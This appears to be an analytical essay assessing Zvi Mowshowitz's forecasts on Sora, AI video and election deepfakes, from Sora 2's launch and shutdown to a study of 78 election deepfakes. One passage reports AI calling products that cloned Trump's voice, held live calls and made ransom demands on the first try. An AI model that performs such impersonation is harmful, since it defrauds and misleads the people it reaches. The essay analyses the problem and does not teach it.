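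Google's Veo 3 followed in May 2025. It could generate speech, music and other sound along with the picture. TechRadar's *Google's Veo 3 marks the end of AI video's 'silent era'* (2025) said tools such as Sora could not do this. Veo 3's clips lasted eight seconds, according to Google's *Break the silence with Veo 3*. In *AI #133* that September, Mowshowitz called it the best video generation tool and noted that its cost had halved.

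On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, which added sound, and an app where users could post ten-second clips, scroll through other people's, and put themselves and their friends into videos. Altman said that to many at OpenAI it felt like the "ChatGPT for creativity" moment. In *Sora and The Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that he would bet against that.

Mowshowitz objected to the app, but he called the model, Sora 2, "quite excellent" and congratulated the team. When he tried it, it was impressive but did not reliably get everything right or always follow instructions, and it refused to show the building of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star, set to uplifting music. He still thought it entirely plausible that someone could use it to produce a real episode of South Park, perhaps faster and more cheaply than the show's makers do now. His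 view had changed greatly since February 2024, when he saw little use for video generators. South Park is a favourable case, though, because its drawing is simple and Sora 2 had evidently learned its characters and their voices.

That ability also led to his complaint about copyright. He quoted a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI planned to let users generate copyrighted characters unless the owners objected, and would not accept a single objection covering a studio's whole catalogue. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to ask owners first, or at least give them an easy way to opt out of everything. He expected a fight with Hollywood, though he noted that Disney had clearly opted out already.

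Mowshowitz thought the social network would be bad for people if it succeeded. He thought short videos chosen by an algorithm were much worse for people than television, and that AI videos optimised to hold attention would be worse still. Altman had promised that if most users, looking back over six months, did not feel that Sora had made their lives better, OpenAI would change the service, or discontinue it if it could not fix the problem. Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI knew how to optimise for this. By the time it asked users, the product would have changed completely, and other companies with similar aims had ended up measuring short-term use.

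But he mainly expected the app to fail, because most people do not want to make videos and few want to watch ten-second AI clips made by their friends. He thought users would lose interest in making videos once they found that theirs averaged five views. He predicted that the app would go the way of Google+ and Clubhouse, two social networks that drew great interest and then faded, "except it happens faster".

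An early investor in the video app Vine made a reasonable case against Mowshowitz's view in Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, arguing that Sora was more about creating videos than watching them. Instagram's filters had made ordinary people feel like photographers, and Sora might do the same for video. The app rose to the top of Apple's App Store, but by November most users were not coming back, according to figures Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #143*. He compared the figures to those of his own failed online card game. They also showed a core of heavy users who made videos and exported them to use elsewhere. Mowshowitz wanted to keep Sora as a tool for making videos and delete "the would-be social network", and the figures suggest that the heavy users were already using it mostly as a tool.

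### Why OpenAI closed it

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. The last day for the app and website would be 26 April, and the API, which let other companies build on the model, would end on 24 September, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. OpenAI also decided against offering video in ChatGPT, Axios reported in *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

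OpenAI's stated reason for shutting down the Sora app was demand for computing power. It told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products that were expensive to run (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*). A few days earlier, executives had reportedly told staff that OpenAI should concentrate on business and productivity software and not let "side quests" distract it. The research team would keep working on world simulation, now to help robots with physical tasks, according to a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). That is close to the use the commenter had suggested in 2024.

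Interest in the app had also collapsed, with monthly downloads falling from about 3.3 million in November to about 1 million in February, according to *Why Sora failed* by the investment research firm Sacra. Sacra estimated that each ten-second clip cost OpenAI about $1.30 to generate, or $7.80 a minute, more than fifteen times the figure Mowshowitz had used. If a clip got the five views he imagined, each view cost 26 cents, far more than a short advertisement is likely to earn. The estimate is rough, since Sacra's figure for total spending, $15 million a day, would mean about 11.5 million clips a day from an app with only 5 million monthly users. But even at a third of the estimated cost, giving away clips that almost nobody watched would have been a poor business. Mowshowitz had identified this case in 2024, but he had imagined the user paying.

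The closure also ended OpenAI's main agreement with Hollywood. Disney had agreed in December 2025 to license characters such as Mickey Mouse and Cinderella for use in Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), the companies wound down the partnership along with the app before anyone outside the companies could make a video with the characters.

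OpenAI discontinued the app almost exactly six months after launch. Altman had promised to do this if the app failed to improve people's lives, but OpenAI did not say that it was acting on that promise. The technology writer John Gruber remembered the app as "kind of fun for a week or two" in a comment collected in *Discontinuing Sora* (Tsai, 2026).

### How his forecasts did

| Forecast | Result |
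|---|---|
| Sora and its like will not make "actually watchable content" by 2025 | Right for films and series, wrong for short clips if 2025 itself counts |
| Text will matter most, then audio, then images, then video | Right about text and video at OpenAI, unclear about the order of audio and images |
| For a while, people will mostly make videos from prepared stills | Plausible before Sora 2, doubtful after it |
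| Hollywood has nothing to fear any time soon | Right as of March 2026 |
| Little effect on Netflix for a while, and probably a negative one | Probably right, on thin evidence |
| Sora's social network will fail like Google+ or Clubhouse, but faster (October 2025) | Right |

Whether Mowshowitz's forecast about watchable content was right depends on what "by 2025" means. If it means the start of that year, the forecast held, since the public had had Sora for only three weeks. If it includes 2025, he was too pessimistic. His standard was "anyone sane wanting to watch it", and in October 2025 he himself found one Sora clip "modestly funny", a fake security-camera video of Altman stealing computer chips from a shop. Users laughed at plenty of others, at least while the app was new. But he had been writing about AI as a source of things to watch in place of shows like Severance, and ten-second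 jokes were far from replacing those.

Mowshowitz's ranking of text above video fits OpenAI's decision to give up video and keep its text and coding products when computing power ran short. That decision shows that text and coding were worth more to OpenAI per chip, though video may still have had value. Google, which owns YouTube, had different reasons to make video tools. By late 2025, staff at Mattel and Toys "R" Us were prototyping characters with Sora, according to Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?*. The usual flaws matter less in a prototype, which only has to convey an idea to colleagues.

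The forecast about stills is hard to assess because no company has published how often people start from an image. One user's account of working before Sora 2 closely matches the forecast. The user would make a starting frame, generate many clips, and edit the good ones together. The Sora app then made it normal to type a sentence and post the result, though users who wanted to appear in a clip first had to upload footage of themselves.

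Mowshowitz reasoned that cheap video would help Netflix's competitors more than it helped Netflix. When Sora 2 came out, he noted that shares of Netflix and Meta had each fallen by a few percent, "presumably on the news". The drop in Netflix shares fits his guess, but shares move that much for many reasons, and Sora 2 was gone within a year.

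## Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

Mowshowitz did not discuss elections in "Sora What". His remarks about them from that week are in "AI #52" and mainly concern cloned voices. He had made his clearest forecast in the newsletter two weeks earlier, before OpenAI showed Sora. He predicted that worries about deepfakes, synthetic recordings that pass for real ones, were "overblown in terms of the 2024 election", though he could imagine faked claims of election fraud causing trouble.

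Mowshowitz based his argument on demand, reasoning that people who want to believe a lie already believe it on poor evidence and don't need a high-quality fake. He thought doubters could still spot the fake, or see somebody else spot it, though better fakes would make this modestly harder.

Mowshowitz was also relaxed about two threats that the AI researcher David Dalrymple ranked above faked recordings: bots that make a cause look popular, and advertisements tailored to each reader. He replied that people can use polls to check whether a cause is popular, and that every campaign can tailor its advertisements. In *AI #53: One More Leap* he repeated the second point about a paper on personality-matched messages, calling them a "symmetrical weapon". That argument doesn't apply well to deepfakes, because a campaign willing to lie gains more from them than one that isn't.

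### The fear before the vote

Other people expected much worse. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni worried about fabricated scenes, such as President Biden being rushed to hospital, and said he was "completely terrified". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said the 2024 elections would be "a mess". Both quotations come from an article in The Information by campaign strategists, who expected a more nuanced effect. GZERO Media's *Deepfake videos are a possible election threat* said that faked images and voices of politicians were already circulating but faked video was still rare. It called video "almost certainly the next frontier".

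OpenAI had listed several precautions on Sora's announcement page. The outside testers included specialists in misinformation. The company was building a classifier to recognise Sora's videos, and if it put the model into a product, it planned to attach C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from. In that product, a filter would refuse prompts asking for a celebrity's likeness, and other classifiers would check every frame before the user saw the video.

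The labels would have been the weakest of these measures, since anyone can remove the metadata by filming a screen, and a classifier for Sora's videos may miss those from other generators. The most effective precaution was to keep the model from the public, which OpenAI did until a month after the US vote. The election therefore doesn't show what effect a public release would have had. Mowshowitz's forecast may have held for video partly because OpenAI waited.

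### Spotting a fake

Mowshowitz said on The Cognitive Revolution that people would learn to spot AI video, if anything, much more easily than artificial photographs, because a viewer needs only one detail that a camera would never have recorded. GZERO Media gave similar reasons, listing blurry spots, lag, breaks between frames and vanishing objects. Mowshowitz also expected detection software to be very good for some time, because judging a video seemed to him much easier than generating one.

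Mowshowitz's evidence was a test by the entrepreneur Gabor Cselle, who asked Google's Gemini 1.5 about a Sora video and got a list of inconsistencies. This is weak evidence, since the test as Mowshowitz described it involved no real videos, and a model that found inconsistencies in every video would pass. Motamed and colleagues' realism test did include real videos, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did little better than chance at identifying Sora's. Sora's physics was poor in the same study, so there were mistakes to find, but Gemini mostly failed to use them. The clips were only a few seconds long, and a detector built for the job might do better. Still, the study used the same model family and video generator as Cselle's test, and its result counts against Mowshowitz's view.

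People who have learned to spot fakes can still miss one when they aren't looking for it. In early February 2024, Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter that a finance worker had paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. The worker had been suspicious, but recognised the people on the call. Mowshowitz presumed the story was true and concluded that nobody would keep relying on video for a payment that large.

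Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch, made a related point about a video that has since been deleted. He said that fooling people with misdirection "doesn't tell you much either way". He was right that it reveals little about the quality of a video model, because posting a clip under a false caption mostly tests whether viewers trust captions. Misdirection matters more in elections, where whoever spreads a fake also chooses the caption.

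When fakes are rare, even a good detector can flag more real videos than fake ones. As a hypothetical example, if one video in a hundred is fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real videos would flag 90 fakes and 495 real videos out of 10,000. About 85% of the flagged videos would be real.

### Impersonation

The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs was preparing for the election year with a list of "no-go voices", starting with the candidates for president in the United States and prime minister in Britain. Mowshowitz loved the idea. He thought a handful of voices, especially those of Biden and Donald Trump, posed most of the danger, and suggested letting other people add their own voices to the list. Midjourney similarly blocked pictures of Biden and Trump, as O'Brien reported in *AI image generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump*.

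Such a list hardly inconveniences honest users, but it protects only the people on it. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tried 40 prompts about the US election on four image generators, including Midjourney and ChatGPT Plus, and got election disinformation in 41% of the 160 attempts. The successful prompts included Biden in a hospital bed, Trump in a jail cell, and boxes of ballots in a dumpster. A list of blocked candidates could stop the first two but not the third, which involves no candidate. The ballot prompt fits the one exception Mowshowitz had made to his forecast, faked evidence of election fraud.

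Another weakness is that an impersonator can use a different tool. Labenz had been testing AI products that make phone calls. He told Mowshowitz that some would clone Trump's voice from 15 to 30 seconds of recording, call a list of numbers and hold live conversations with whoever answered. He had also got such products to make ransom demands on the first try. He wondered whether to campaign for better standards among developers, perhaps with a hall of shame.

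Mowshowitz doubted that having applications refuse harmful requests would achieve much. If 98 of 100 applications refuse to fake a voice for a ransom call, a criminal can use one of the other two. Refusals would still put some people off, and others might suspect that the last two were traps. But he also worried that if responsible companies refuse harmless requests, their users will move to tools that permit everything, much as a ban on marijuana sends buyers to people who also sell cocaine. And as long as companies release open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, new applications will be cheap to build. ElevenLabs' list avoids driving away honest users, but it does nothing about open models. It helps to the extent that ElevenLabs' clones are better or easier to make than the alternatives.

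#### The FTC proposal

On 15 February 2024, the day OpenAI previewed Sora, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a rule banning the impersonation of individuals. The FTC was finishing a similar rule about governments and businesses. It also asked whether to ban firms, such as AI platforms, from providing goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, are being used to harm consumers through impersonation.

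Mowshowitz found it odd that banning impersonation needed a new rule, since he assumed this kind of fraud was already illegal. He accepted that the main effect was to make it easier to recover money from scammers. He was largely right about the rule against impersonating governments and businesses, which let the FTC seek repayment directly in federal court after a 2021 Supreme Court ruling had limited its power to do so.

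Mowshowitz was much more concerned about the clause on tools. He had "absolutely no idea" how a company could stop people from using its service for impersonation. He thought the clause looked like a de facto ban on voice services that let users choose any voice, and therefore on all open voice models. He thought image generators would also need tight restrictions once they were good enough, and that Midjourney was at least on the edge of that. Video software was "safe for now" from the rule, but only because it was not yet good enough.

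His reading had some support. FTC chair Lina Khan said the clause would apply to the developer of an "AI software tool" who met its knowledge condition, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation-Fraud Rulemaking* (2024). The FTC argued that existing law already prohibited supplying the means for such fraud, so the clause would not make anything newly illegal or create compliance costs.

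The disagreement is over the meaning of "reason to know". Anyone who releases an open voice model has reason to know that someone will use it to impersonate people. If that general knowledge is enough for liability, Mowshowitz was right to call the clause a ban. Most developers could comply if liability instead requires reason to suspect a particular customer or scheme.

Industry groups raised much the same concern. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed the claim about costs but supported the ban on impersonating individuals. The trade groups TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association questioned whether the clause would discourage legitimate products. In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with the clause on tools "at this time" and scheduled a hearing on the rest of the proposal, according to the Federal Register (2024). The clause did not take effect, so it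 is unknown whether it would have amounted to the ban Mowshowitz feared.

### Real recordings that people call fake

Once people know that convincing deepfakes exist, a politician can also dismiss a genuine recording as AI, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. In "AI #52", Mowshowitz quoted someone posting as Seva, who considered this a bigger threat than the fakes themselves. Seva argued that fakes add little because people have always found flimsy evidence for what they want to believe.

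Mowshowitz thought this was already happening. His example was a video that he found clearly real but that the researcher Daniel Eth had wondered might be AI-generated. Eth decided it probably wasn't, because the event didn't seem very unlikely to him, the clip had sound and was longer than most AI videos, and he mildly trusted the account that posted it. Length and sound soon became much less useful as clues, because generators began to make longer clips and add sound. Trust in the account has remained more useful.

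This supports Mowshowitz's reply to Seva. He expected people to adapt by developing ways to prove that a recording is genuine and by relying more on sources with a good record. He thought being a source that makes clear what it knows and how it knows it would become extremely valuable. He wondered whether this might even improve public knowledge, since people had so far been able to get away with being sloppy. Newcomers would be at a disadvantage because they would have to build credibility the way people build a credit score.

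A week later he responded to Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, who had compared AI-generated junk on the internet to extra poison in drinking water. Mowshowitz called it a very good metaphor but disagreed with its implications. He argued that people who already filter their water are fine until the filters fail, and he expected advanced AI to get past some of them. He thought lists of trusted sources, which vouch for other sources, should keep working even if nearly everything else online is junk.

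But this mainly helps people who want to know what is true. Mowshowitz himself says that many people look for support for what they already believe. They can fill their lists with sources that provide it. A politician who claims that a real recording is fake may only need supporters to accept the excuse.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed a different remedy, which included requiring political messages to disclose any use of AI within 60 days of an election. Mowshowitz responded, "sure, all right, fine?" He thought the proposal was not especially useful but would do little harm. He was more critical of Congress, which had failed to pass even basic rules on deepfakes and left states feeling they had to act.

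New York law came to allow AI in campaign advertisements if the campaign discloses it, according to OnlySky's *AI ushers in the post-truth era of politics*. OnlySky also described a dispute that shows the limits of disclosure. An audio analysis of an advertisement by Zohran Mamdani, then a New York assemblyman, concluded that the voice was probably not natural human speech, partly because the pitch varied so little. His campaign responded by releasing a reel of him getting his lines wrong during filming. OnlySky found the reel convincing, but noted that a determined sceptic could say the campaign had faked it too.

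The case supports Seva's worry and shows that technical analysis can add to the problem. It also fits Mowshowitz's expectation that people would find ways to prove a recording genuine, at least when they have kept the raw footage. But a politician's accuser usually has only one clip. Disclosure would not have helped Mamdani, because the absence of a label would not convince someone who already suspects a campaign of hiding its use of AI.

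### Counting the fakes of 2024

The best check on Mowshowitz's election forecast is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI-made political content in elections around the world in 2024. For each case, they judged whether its maker meant to deceive anyone and, if so, estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

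They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, apparently to improve their material in 19 of them. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation.

The other 39 cases included four financial scams. Imitating any of the deceptive items with actors, voice impersonators or ordinary editing software would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to use a hired actor and no AI.

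"Cheap fakes", made without AI, were also more common. The News Literacy Project, which tracked misinformation about the US election, found them seven times as often as AI-generated content. In India, somebody cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation was much like the one Mowshowitz had given for his forecast. They said that people readily accept crude fakes that match their views and that even polished fakes rarely persuade anyone else. They added that this may apply best to polarised, close races in which both sides already reach their voters. To their knowledge, in every country that had voted by then, AI misinformation had much less effect than people had feared.

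The study supports Mowshowitz's forecast, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The database contains only fakes that somebody noticed. Readers discussed this on Kapoor and Narayanan's blog, where one also objected that the essay left out AI images of failed disaster relief, which Republican politicians had begged people to stop sharing.
- Another list, from the German Marshall Fund, has 133 entries, though it goes back to September 2023.
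- A count of cases gives the same weight to a clip that ten people saw and one that ten million saw, and the study did not measure whether anyone changed their vote.
- Kapoor and Narayanan had argued before the election that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, and they judged the makers' intentions themselves.

Their cost estimates also fit some uses of AI better than others. They discuss a robocall in which a clone of Biden's voice asked people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the person responsible $6 million. Since the call was a fixed recording, a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. The products Labenz had tested could hold a separate live conversation with each person on a long list, which no impersonator can do for a few hundred dollars.

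The study does not test Seva's argument either. Kapoor and Narayanan call the liar's dividend a real danger but set it aside as a different problem from misinformation.

### After 2024

OpenAI loosened its rules as its tools improved. Its earlier models had refused to make pictures of celebrities, but by April 2025 the University of Technology Sydney (2025) saw an obvious shift in the company's attitude towards moderating content. After Sora 2 came out that autumn, a public backlash led OpenAI to take requests from public figures who wanted to restrict the use of their likenesses in fake videos, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Chatbots and deepfakes are eroding our shared reality* (2025). Public figures would have had much less reason to complain if the app had refused celebrity likenesses, as the filter OpenAI described in February 2024 was supposed to do.

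The Berkman Klein Center summarised an article by Ethan Zuckerman, one of its associates, who argued that AI could not reliably tell whether a video was fake. He thought fabricated images would probably soon influence a major election, especially now that President Trump had embraced AI-generated content. He expected governments to respond by requiring watermarks, which he thought people would easily get around. Mowshowitz had been more hopeful about detection in 2024, but his doubts about policing individual applications lead to a similar view of watermarks.

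The 2026 midterms were the first US national elections after Sora's public release. The American Prospect's *American Politics Is Already Inundated With AI Deepfakes. It’s Only Getting Worse* argued that the new fakes were unlike those of 2024 and that bad actors would use the best available tools to weaken voters' confidence in elections. The article warns about what people will attempt, but doesn't measure how many votes or minds the fakes changed. The argument about demand accounts less well for the danger it describes. A fake such as the ballots in the dumpster can shake confidence in a count without winning anyone over to the other side, because it gives the losing side's voters a reason to reject the result, and many of them will already want one.
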